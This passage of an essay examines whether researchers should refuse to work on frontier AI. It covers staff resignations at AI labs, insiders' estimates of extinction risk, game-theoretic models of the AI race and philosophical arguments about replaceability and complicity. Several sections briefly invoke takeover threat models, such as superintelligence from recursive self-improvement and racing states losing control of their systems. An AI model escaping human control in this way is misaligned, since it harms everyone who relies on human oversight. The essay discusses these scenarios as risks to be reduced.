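# Refusing to build advanced AI and political responsibility for the AI race

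## The choice facing researchers and the race behind it

A researcher who believes that advanced AI may end in catastrophe can refuse to help build it, but other people and companies continue the work.

The problem arises at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that by June 2025 at least ten people had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology's power. More have quit since, but many colleagues who share their fears have stayed, some to make the systems safer from within.

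### Forms of abstention

Abstention means declining, on moral grounds, to do work that advances frontier AI. Someone who leaves an AI company for a better salary has not abstained, even though the company loses the same labor.

Never joining an AI company is the least visible form of refusal, because even the company may not know that it lost a candidate. People already working at one can refuse in part, by turning down capability work (making models more able or more autonomous) and doing only safety work (keeping models controllable and hard to misuse). The boundary between the two is blurred, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

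Employees can also quit. Some do so silently, withdrawing their labour without telling colleagues or the public why, while others quit publicly. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, in February 2026 Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in a newspaper essay about advertising in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published a letter warning that the world was in peril. A public resignation can also be partly an appeal to others to abstain. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, he called on other staff to rethink their own work, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

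The last form is collective withdrawal, in which a group stops the same work at the same time, or each member promises to stop once enough others have promised. This requires a greater commitment than a petition. The employees who signed a letter on pacing in July 2026 called for a slowdown, but signing it did not commit them to stop working.

The Chinese commentary account 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, summarised New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of them said the first step was not wanting to take part, the second was resigning, and the third was probably telling people, but had no idea what the fourth was.

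### What insiders say about the danger

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, and Hubinger said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve it for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported this statement and one from a colleague, Samuel Marks, who had the impression that senior employees generally worry more than junior ones.

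Hubinger then narrowed the claim. Financial Express (2026) reported that he rates the risk from present models as low and fears superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to refuse, because few of these researchers think the models they work on now will kill anyone, but they think those models are a step towards one that might.

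Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go really, really well, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). A syndicated article on NDTV gives his range as 10 to 25%. His figure is not directly comparable with Hubinger's, because Hubinger named an outcome and a deadline, while Amodei, asked about the destruction of humanity, answered with a looser phrase and no date. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped found the field, has estimated a 10 to 20% chance of extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). There is no record of past cases from which to derive these numbers, and according to the same article, a figure of 10% can be shorthand inside a company for enormous uncertainty.

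Estimates of the risk differ widely. *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk*, an online summary of the debate, lists a 2023 survey of nearly 2,800 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% for human extinction or severe disempowerment by 2100. It also lists a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, put the chance of extinction at 0.38%. Both results predate the rapid advances of 2026. An essay in Noema disputes the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. It points out that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period probably helped to destroy three-quarters of all species, many of them likely more intelligent than plants. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks intelligence alone explains extinctions, but because plants have no goals, it does little to show that a powerful system outside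 human control would be harmless.

Critics also say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would favour incumbents. The charge is somewhat persuasive against an executive about to sell shares to the public, but much less so against an employee who resigns.

Researchers face a moral question even before they settle on an estimate of the risk, because even a 0.38% risk to eight billion people means an expected loss of about thirty million lives. The estimate still matters to the rest of the argument, since the companies defend their work partly by weighing the risk against the gains.

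### Why the companies build anyway

The NDTV article gives three common reasons for building advanced AI: its benefits, the need to study its dangers up close, and the presence of rivals.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, people would die because of a delay, and anyone who argues for slowing down has to count those deaths. The argument from benefits is weaker on who decides, because the people who would bear the risk include billions who have never been asked whether they accept it in exchange for faster cures.

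The argument for close study is that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building some of it first, much as engineers can test a spacecraft fully only in space. Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases each model, learns from its faults and corrects them in the next. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were so limited that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says present models offer a wealth of insight. Once there are models worth studying, the need for study is no longer a reason to hurry on to the next generation, and Amodei himself now uses the point to argue for going slower.

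Each company doubts that its rivals would use the technology wisely, so each wants to get there first. Amodei adds that not building AI may hand it to authoritarian governments. Similarly, Coxon said that staff at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe they must do it themselves because no one else will act responsibly.

Amodei (2026) presents a more hopeful version of this reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a careful company can set standards that others feel pressure to match. He calls this a race to the top. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. A company that enters the race to make it safer therefore also speeds it up, and he does not measure which effect is larger.

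### Two kinds of race

In a competitive race, each developer moves faster, or spends less on safety, than it would if it could count on its rivals to hold back. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, describes how such a race escalates. When one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's worsens, which gives the others a reason to cut their own safety work. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but according to the paper, they do not cut safety in the same way because regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum standard.

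Two companies, A and B, are enough to show the structure of the race. Each either holds back or races. Each cell in the tables below gives A's result first, then B's, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The numbers are only illustrative.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between two rivals, A and B, each does best by racing, whatever the other does. If B holds back, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

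| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

An assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, differs only in that the 3s and 4s are swapped. Each company now prefers joint restraint to winning, perhaps because its managers expect the same disaster to destroy both winner and loser. A does best by holding back if B holds back, and by racing if B races. Both may still race, but only because neither trusts the other to hold back.

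Askell and colleagues express the role of trust in a formula. Let p be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will hold back. Holding back is rational for A when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where a is A's payoff from joint restraint, b from holding back alone, c from racing alone and d from joint racing. With the numbers in the assurance game, the condition holds as soon as p is greater than one half. With those in the prisoner's dilemma, the left side falls short by exactly 1 at every value of p, so no amount of trust will do. The cost of being let down matters too. If holding back alone were ruinous, worth −2 instead of 1, then A in the assurance game would need to be more than 80% sure of B. Askell and colleagues conclude that the assurance game is the easier problem: every change that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would solve it as well, and some smaller changes would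 also be enough.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* reports a remark that sounds more like an assurance game: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not want to coordinate. Such remarks don't show which game a company is in, because joint restraint beats joint racing in both, and a company in either would gladly call for everyone to slow down. The difference would show only in what the company did once it was confident that its rivals had stopped.

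The answer may also depend on how dangerous the technology is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that choose their development speed, from zero to one, at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

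The model condenses the danger of racing into one number, the effective hazard, and two cutoffs divide its range:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing, that is, limiting their speed together so that safety can keep up. There is no dilemma for them here, since both earn more by racing together than by pacing together. Any wider loss falls on everybody else.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, which means that neither firm gains by departing from the pattern alone. This is the territory of the assurance game.
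- Above (1 − g)α, pacing remains an equilibrium and racing at all times does not.

In one worked example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and Fudenberg and Koh set the hazard at 0.9. If a firm with a small lead slowed down while its rival kept racing, it would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it raced straight away. The gap is only about 1.5%, but a profit-maximising leader would still race, even though both firms would do better if both paced.

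The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that firms care about disaster only because they would lose profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also weighed the wider harm would find pacing easier. It also assumes that firms agree on the size of the hazard, which real firms may not. Askell and colleagues warn that a company that underestimates the risk makes cooperation harder for the cautious ones. The disagreement over whether the danger is 0.38% or 10% is therefore partly a disagreement about which game the companies are playing.

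The difference between the games matters in practice to someone who refuses alone. Suppose, generously, that a researcher's refusal slows the company down. Whether it would depends on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work. The company is then practising unilateral restraint, holding back without any assurance that others will. In the prisoner's dilemma, it drops from 2 to 1 while its rival climbs from 2 to 4, so the rival has no reason to follow. More refusals at the same company would not help. Something like a law with penalties has to change the payoffs. In the assurance game, the company also drops to 1 at first, but the rival, which gets 3 by racing on, would get 4 by holding back as well. If the rival sees the slowdown and believes it will last, it has a reason to join. A refusal may therefore lead other companies to hold back too, but only if they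 can observe it. A promise to stop if others stop avoids most of the risk of going first.

The tables cover only what companies gain and lose. A person may have reasons to stay out of a harmful project even if refusing will not stop it, so the tables do not show that such a refusal is pointless.

### The same question without extinction

People who think the talk of extinction is overblown can face the same choice. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon that permitted what the NDTV article called "killer drones", and opposition to military work was also among the motives in the New York Magazine interviews. Askell and colleagues mention companies that forgo revenue by refusing to build facial recognition systems that might undermine civil liberties. A competitor can sell such a system instead, so an engineer who refuses to write the code faces the same puzzle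 as a researcher who fears superintelligence.

These cases are harder in one respect, because selfish companies have less reason to hold back. The risk of extinction gives even them some reason, since it would kill their managers along with everyone else, but the harm from a surveillance system falls mainly on the people it watches. A company that sells one has little to fear from it unless the law or customers penalize the company, so the payoffs are more likely to resemble the prisoner's dilemma.

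### Four separate questions

Arguments about abstention tend to run together four questions that can have different answers.

Whether it is wrong to build frontier AI is a question about the whole enterprise, and the answer may depend on how fast it is built and with what safeguards. Amodei, for instance, thinks it is right to build it carefully but reckless to build it too fast.

A person's view of AI development as a whole does not settle whether it is wrong for a particular person to join. Someone can condemn the enterprise and still think that a safety researcher may work inside it, as a doctor may treat soldiers in an unjust war. Someone can also approve of building AI in general but consider a given company too careless to work for.

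A person can be right to refuse to build advanced AI and still owe something more, such as warning the public or helping to get a law passed. Whether they do depends on whether understanding the situation gives a person duties beyond refusing.

Governments and company boards are the obvious candidates for fixing the race, but the duty could also fall on researchers who stay and on voters who have never trained a model. Whether it is wrong to do the work is a separate question. An employee who believes that only governments can stop the race needs a further argument to conclude that there is nothing wrong with taking the job. A researcher who has resigned from work he thinks is wrong also needs a further argument to conclude that the race is now somebody else's problem.

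## What difference one researcher's refusal makes

A researcher who thinks about leaving a frontier AI company will eventually hear that leaving would change nothing, because the company would fill the vacancy. This replaceability argument is much older than AI. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) observed that most people do not take it very seriously when they consider actual cases, but that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to challenge.

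### "If I do not do it, someone else will"

In full, the argument runs like this:

1. If I refuse this work, someone else will do it.
2. That person will do it as soon, as well and as carefully as I would, so the outcome will be the same.
3. Taking part in a harmful project is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse than it would otherwise have been.
4. So it is not wrong for me to do the work.

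The conclusion follows from the premises. Premises 1 and 2 are claims about the labour market and the people in it, and evidence could show them to be false. Premise 3 is a moral claim, and many philosophers reject it. Katz, writing about consumers, argues that a purchase can contribute causally to a harm even when so many other people buy the product that the one purchase makes no difference. But even someone who accepts premise 3 has reason to doubt the argument.

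One reason is that premise 1 can be true of each researcher and false of all of them together. If one employee out of 2,000 resigns, the company hires a substitute. If all 2,000 resigned and every qualified outsider turned the jobs down, the company could not replace them. So each of the 2,000 could sincerely use the argument while together they did something none of them could defend.

The argument also applies to people who join a company to make it safer. If researchers are interchangeable, a safety researcher adds little by joining, because another would have taken the post. To avoid this conclusion, a recruiter would have to show that good safety researchers are scarcer than good capability researchers.

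### Glover's bandits

People often confuse the excuse "someone else will do it" with "my part is too small to matter". Glover answers the second with his best-known example. In the version in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a plate of 100 beans. If each bandit took one villager's lunch, each would clearly do harm. Suppose instead that each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet all the lunches are gone.

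Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm. He calls this the Principle of Divisibility. The bandits took 10,000 beans between them, so each is responsible for taking 100 beans, or one lunch, as if he had robbed one person.

Dividing up the harm has odd results in other cases. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines five people who together save 25 lives, though four of them would have been enough. If each rescuer is credited with saving five lives, the fifth could justify staying with the group even if someone else, whom only he could have saved, died as a result. Kagan argues that this happens because a person's share of a total doesn't show what would have happened without that person.

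The principle also fits best where harm comes in degrees, as hunger does. Human extinction is more like the power shutdown in another of Glover's examples, where a person who switches on an electric heater during a shortage may cause one or may have no effect.

Glover's bandits also have no substitutes. Suppose that another hungry bandit is waiting to replace each one who stays at home. A bandit who refuses then saves the villagers no beans, even though the Principle of Divisibility still assigns him a share of the harm if he takes part. Glover's example defeats the excuse that one's part is too small, but not the excuse that someone else would do it anyway.

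### Parfit on what people do together

Derek Parfit's discussion of substitutes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) begins with a point that favours the replaceability argument. In his example, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth person could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If the fifth counted an equal share of the hundred lives as his own, he would credit himself with twenty, join the others and let ten people die needlessly. Parfit's rule is to compare what would happen if one acted with what would happen if one did not. By that test, a person who saves a life that somebody else would certainly have saved has done no good that should count in the decision, and a researcher with an equally able substitute does no harm.

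But Parfit thinks this test is incomplete. If X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither X nor Y makes a difference. It would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit therefore adds that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone harms nobody.

Without a limit on membership, everyone on Earth would belong to every harmful group. Parfit therefore defines the group that does the harm as the smallest one that would have prevented it if all its members had acted differently. X and Y form such a group. Fred Astaire, who was not there, is not a member, because X and Y could have prevented the harm without him. In the AI race, rivals would carry on if one company stopped, so the smallest group whose restraint would prevent a catastrophe probably includes researchers at several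 companies.

Parfit's limit is hard to apply when there are more contributors than the harm requires. If five people stand on a platform that needs four, the lift would fail if any two of them stepped off, so there are several smallest groups. Parfit deals with such cases by asking what people have reason to believe when they act. In one case, altruists pour pints of water into a cart for thirsty wounded men. A person who arrives when the cart is full has no reason to add another pint, because the water would only overflow.

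Parfit holds that someone ought to join in a beneficial group act if, among other things, he believes that enough others will join. A researcher who expects almost no colleagues to refuse therefore has no duty to refuse under this principle. Under Parfit's matching principle for harm, someone acts wrongly by joining in acts that cause suffering if he believes that enough others will join and the suffering would be greatest if all did. A researcher at a fully staffed company can be quite sure that enough others will keep building, so taking part may be wrong under the harm principle even where the benefit principle does not require refusal.

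Whether Parfit's principle condemns one researcher's taking part depends on its condition that the suffering would be greatest if all take part. If 1,999 researchers would bring about the catastrophe as surely as 2,000, the last one adds nothing. Parfit considers a similar objection to his example of a thousand torturers, each of whom raises the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. He replies that the principle needs a complicated qualification, which he does not supply.

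Kagan has a more basic worry about appeals to groups. Even if a group has a duty, he writes, "I am not the group, but only a member". Someone would have to explain how a member inherits the group's duty, and what the member should do when it conflicts with the good he could do alone. A researcher would face this conflict if her group had a duty to stop building advanced AI, but her quitting would achieve nothing and staying would let her do some useful safety work.

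Parfit gives part of an answer. He says that someone who did the best he could alone may still have failed to do what he ought, if he could have persuaded a group to do something better. On this view, a researcher who asks only whether to stay or quit is making a mistake.

### Small chances of large effects

Kagan thinks most puzzles of this kind disappear once people take small chances seriously. In some cases, he says, every act makes a difference too small to perceive, as when a thousand people each slightly raise the current in a torture machine. In others, most acts do nothing and one triggers the whole effect.

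His example of triggering is a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order and a 24 in 25 chance of changing nothing. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one more chicken raised and killed. In general, if n people act and exactly one of the acts triggers the bad result, the expected net harm of each act is

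(B − g) / n,

where B is the size of the total harm and g the total good that the acts do. When the harm is larger than the good, each act does more harm than good in expectation, although most of the acts turn out to be harmless.

Parfit had already argued that nobody should ignore a tiny chance when the stakes are very high. It may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer who ignored the same chance of killing a million people would be reckless.

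Parfit believes that pain can become worse by an amount too small to notice, while Kagan finds this hard to take seriously. Their dispute matters less for AI than for torture machines, because an AI catastrophe either happens or does not. A researcher's contribution slightly changes the probability or date of that catastrophe.

Kagan's calculation has a weakness too, because the chance of being the trigger is 1/n only if the agent has no idea where the threshold lies and the system has no slack. A butcher who always orders too many chickens and throws away the extras can absorb one lost sale without changing his order. A company with a long queue of good applicants may similarly absorb one resignation. The chance that a refusal matters is then far below 1/n, though rarely zero.

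### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A company has 2,000 equally productive researchers. One leaves, and after three months the company finds a replacement who is 90% as productive. During the first year the company loses a quarter of one researcher's annual work while the post is empty, and a tenth of the work over the remaining three quarters:

(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10) / 2,000 = 0.0001625, or about 0.016% of a year's work.

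If progress is proportional to work, one researcher's refusal delays the company by about 1.4 hours. In each later year, the less productive replacement delays it by another 26 minutes.

Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would give safety research enough extra time to cut the chance of losing all 8 billion human lives by one percentage point. A year's delay would then save 80 million lives in expectation, and the first-year delay of 1.4 hours would save 0.0001625 × 80 million, or about 13,000.

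This is a startling number for one resignation. On these assumptions, the researcher's leaving would delay the company by less than an afternoon, which is almost no difference to its schedule. But even that short a delay makes a large difference to expected deaths, because so many people are at risk.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed benefit of delay. If a year's delay cut the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, the resignation would save 130 lives in expectation. But delay could also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. About 60 million people die every year, or nearly 10,000 in 1.4 hours. If the AI would have prevented half of those deaths, the almost 5,000 lives lost would offset a large part of the 13,000 saved. Amodei and others argue for building AI because it would bring faster cures, and that argument therefore applies to one resignation as much as to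 a national pause.

### Where the sum breaks down

The calculation assumes that delaying one company delays the arrival of dangerous AI, which may not be true if a rival is ahead. A company in third place can be delayed by 1.4 hours or a month without changing when someone first builds a dangerous system. If the researcher moves to the rival, that may happen sooner. How much the lost work matters depends on how it affects the leading company and how the other companies respond.

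It also assumes that effects are proportional. Suppose a training run cannot start until the company has enough chips. If the researchers' code is ready two weeks before the chips, a delay of 1.4 hours changes nothing. If the code is the last thing missing, a key person's absence may delay the run by days. Proportionality is a reasonable guess about the average over many such situations when nobody knows which one applies, but a researcher inside the company often does know. The only person able to fix a critical system has far more influence than 1 in 2,000, and someone on an overstaffed product team has less.

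The replacement may be less careful as well. The people most worried about catastrophe are the most likely to leave, so those who take their places may worry less on average. A small increase in risk would cancel the gain of thirteen thousand lives. That is about one in 600,000 of the world's 8 billion people, so the resignation would do more harm than good if swapping one researcher for a less careful one raised the chance of catastrophe by more than that. Nobody can measure a difference that small. Replaceability is therefore a weaker reason to stay than it first appears, because the effect of leaving depends on how the replacement would differ. The case for staying is strong only for a person whose care would affect what the company does.

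The effect of a refusal also depends on where the replacement comes from and what the departing researcher does next. If the company hires from a university, the university loses a researcher, and if it hires from a rival, part of the delay reappears at the rival. A researcher who leaves capability work for safety research at a nonprofit may do more good through the new work than through the 1.4-hour delay.

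### How replaceable scientists are

The figures in the example, three months and 90%, are guesses. The best evidence on the effect of losing a scientist comes from sudden deaths, because they are unrelated to the scientist's work. People usually leave jobs for reasons connected with their work, so a team that loses members that way may already have been declining.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) tracked the output of people who had written papers with 112 eminent academic life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. The collaborators' publication rate, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% on average and did not recover. MIT News, covering an earlier version of the study, reported that the effect appeared only some years after the death and that current collaborations did not suffer, so disrupted projects were probably not the cause. The losses were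 more closely tied to working on the same subjects than to working in the same building or being friends, which fits the view that the stars had been a source of ideas.

If a senior AI researcher's departure had the same effect, the worked example would leave out most of the loss. If the researcher had 20 close collaborators in the company and the output of each fell by 5 to 8%, the company would lose 1 to 1.6 researcher-years of work each year, compared with 0.325 in the first year of the worked example. A few central people could have several times more influence than their own output suggests, and a company could not restore that influence by filling one vacancy.

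But the same line of research also contains evidence that a field can replace a star scientist even when the star's collaborators cannot. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined whole fields after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. Collaborators published less in the affected fields, but people who had never worked with the star published markedly more, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. For someone who wants to slow AI as a whole, the effect on the field matters more than the effect on collaborators.

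Neither study is about AI companies. Academic stars are not typical researchers, publications are not the same as more capable models, and a researcher who resigns, unlike one who dies, can take ideas to a competitor. Still, the studies make it unlikely that premises 1 and 2 are true of everybody. The premises are probably close to true of a recent graduate on a large team, but clearly false, at least within the company, of someone whose ideas dozens of colleagues build on.

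### A model of the race

A delay at one company affects everyone's safety differently depending on that company's position in the race. The standard model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes its components. Each team has a capability c, which measures how fast it could build transformative AI without safety precautions. It chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it avoids disaster if it wins. Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, because it hits them all equally.

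The model also includes enmity, e, between 0 and 1. A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's safe victory as being as bad as a disaster.

When all the capabilities are public, the equilibrium depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second-best. The leader wins with safety

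s = Δ / e,

or with s = 1 if Δ is larger than e. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

An invented case shows why the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. The leader has capability 1.0, the second team 0.8 and a third team 0.5, with e = 0.5. The gap is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and its score is 0.6. The second team could overtake it only by going below a safety level of 0.2. Winning at 0.2 is worth 0.2 to the second team, and losing to a leader with safety 0.4 is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader had chosen 0.5 instead, the second team would have overtaken it, because it could have won with safety just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by losing.

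Weakening different teams then has very different effects:

| Change | Gap between the top two | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.20 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Leader loses 0.05 of capability | 0.15 | 0.30 | 70% |
| Second team loses 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Third team loses 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Leader stops altogether | 0.30 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Second team stops altogether | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0% |

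A few resignations at the leading company shrink its lead and raise the risk, because it must cut its precautions to stay ahead. The same resignations would lower the risk at the second company and have no effect on it at the third. In this case, a walkout large enough to remove the leader from the race also lowers the risk, because the new leader has a wider lead than the old one had. Small and mass refusals at the same company can therefore have opposite effects, so a researcher cannot infer the effect of a small refusal from that of a mass one.

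Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, particularly when risk-taking matters more than skill. If each team's capability is a random draw between 0 and 1, enmity is total and all teams know each other's capabilities, the average risk with n teams is n/(n + 1). The risk rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five because the top two teams tend to be closer in capability when there are more teams.

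They also found, more surprisingly, that information can make the race more dangerous. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk in the same example is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Teams cut their safety almost to nothing when they know the race is close, which they can't do without that information. In this model, a researcher who resigns and reveals how narrow the company's lead is could therefore increase the risk. But the model leaves out governments, and the same disclosure might persuade a real government to act.

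The model is not enough to decide whether anyone should resign. Its teams choose their level of safety once and care only about finishing first, so they gain nothing if everyone finishes later. A resignation at the leading company may both give safety research more time and narrow the company's lead. The worked example counted only the first effect, and *Racing to the Precipice* counts only the second. Fudenberg and Koh's model comes closer to covering both, because in it safety research accumulates over time and slower development is valuable.

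### When trust decides the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, lowering enmity reduces the risk, as widening the lead does. If enmity (e) falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, with all capabilities unchanged, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the risk falls from 60% to 50%. Later work examines whether rivals could agree not to race at all.

Supporters of a race to artificial superintelligence usually assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues from these assumptions that a race between the United States and its rivals would be extremely dangerous. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack before that happens, the racing states may lose control of the systems, and liberal democracy may not survive such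 a concentration of power. Each state should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race. The paper calls this a trust dilemma, which has the structure of an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and concludes that cooperation is achievable.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result. In its model, the players deploy AI too early however large the resulting disaster would be, although many people assume that a terrible enough disaster would deter everyone. The reasoning is clearest for a player who is certain that the rival will go ahead. The disaster would strike that player either way, so only the prize for being first affects the decision. This is the replaceability argument again, applied to a company or a state instead of a researcher.

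As in the assurance game, much depends on how likely a player thinks the rival is to hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies four assumptions behind the case for a national race, including that another actor is racing or is likely to. It argues that the case faces severe difficulties even for people who share much of that outlook. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

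Not every model treats the disaster as shared. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly, but only unsafe developers risk a disaster, and it harms only the developer that causes it. That assumption fits a scandal that ruins one careless company better than it fits extinction. It also gives the careless company a selfish reason to be careful, which mostly disappears when the disaster is shared.

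On the trust view, a researcher's refusal probably matters less for the labour it withholds than for its effect on what rivals expect. A delay of 1.4 hours will not reassure a rival company, let alone a foreign government, but a walkout by people whose employer could not continue without them might.

### When AI does the research

All of these estimates assume that companies need human researchers, but the nature of that need has changed in the past year. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study of how much AI speeds up AI development, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed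 roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considers that figure very uncertain.

If the old pace of research is 1 and the new pace is 2, the acceleration is 1, and 80% of it is 0.8. On this simple reading, the added use of AI accounts for about 40% of the present pace, not 80%. The company would not necessarily be able to lose 40% of its people without slowing down, however. Staff told METR that AI contributes mainly by assisting researchers and much less through fully autonomous work, so a researcher who leaves also takes away the work that AI did under their direction.

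Automation can thus weaken the effect of a refusal by replacing researchers, or strengthen it by making each remaining researcher more productive. In the worked example, if AI can cover 80% of the missing work while the post is empty, the first-year delay falls from 1.4 hours to about 33 minutes. If AI instead lets the company produce the same output with 1,000 researchers rather than 2,000, and each is as hard to replace as before, one departure delays the company by almost three hours.

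The evidence suggests the second effect still matters for some people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The researchers who make those contributions may have more influence than they had two years ago, while those whose work AI can mostly do have less.

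Employees' own impressions are a poor guide to which group they belong to. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by as much. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also had access to data on which staff had contributed to progress. Such data would help test premise 2, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

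How long this influence will last matters more. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions by AI would soon play a larger role. It also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, though it was not confident about this. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and nearly all of that research is plausibly automated by the end of the year. It could easily be wrong by years, but if it is roughly right, researchers who wait to refuse until the danger is obvious may find that the company no longer needs them.

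## Complicity in imposing a shared risk

A researcher may be complicit in what an AI company does even if a substitute would do the same work. Someone who is complicit is morally responsible for a wrong done with or by others because she knowingly took part in it or contributed to it. If complicity does not depend on changing the outcome, the researcher may have a reason to refuse the work even when the company no longer needs her.

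### Kutz and the bombing of Dresden

The American legal philosopher Christopher Kutz uses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945 as the central example in his account of complicity. According to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, 8,000 crewmen flew in 1,000 planes, and the firestorm probably killed 35,000 civilians without helping to defeat Nazism. Just as many would have died if 999 planes had flown, so each crewman could truthfully say that he made no difference.

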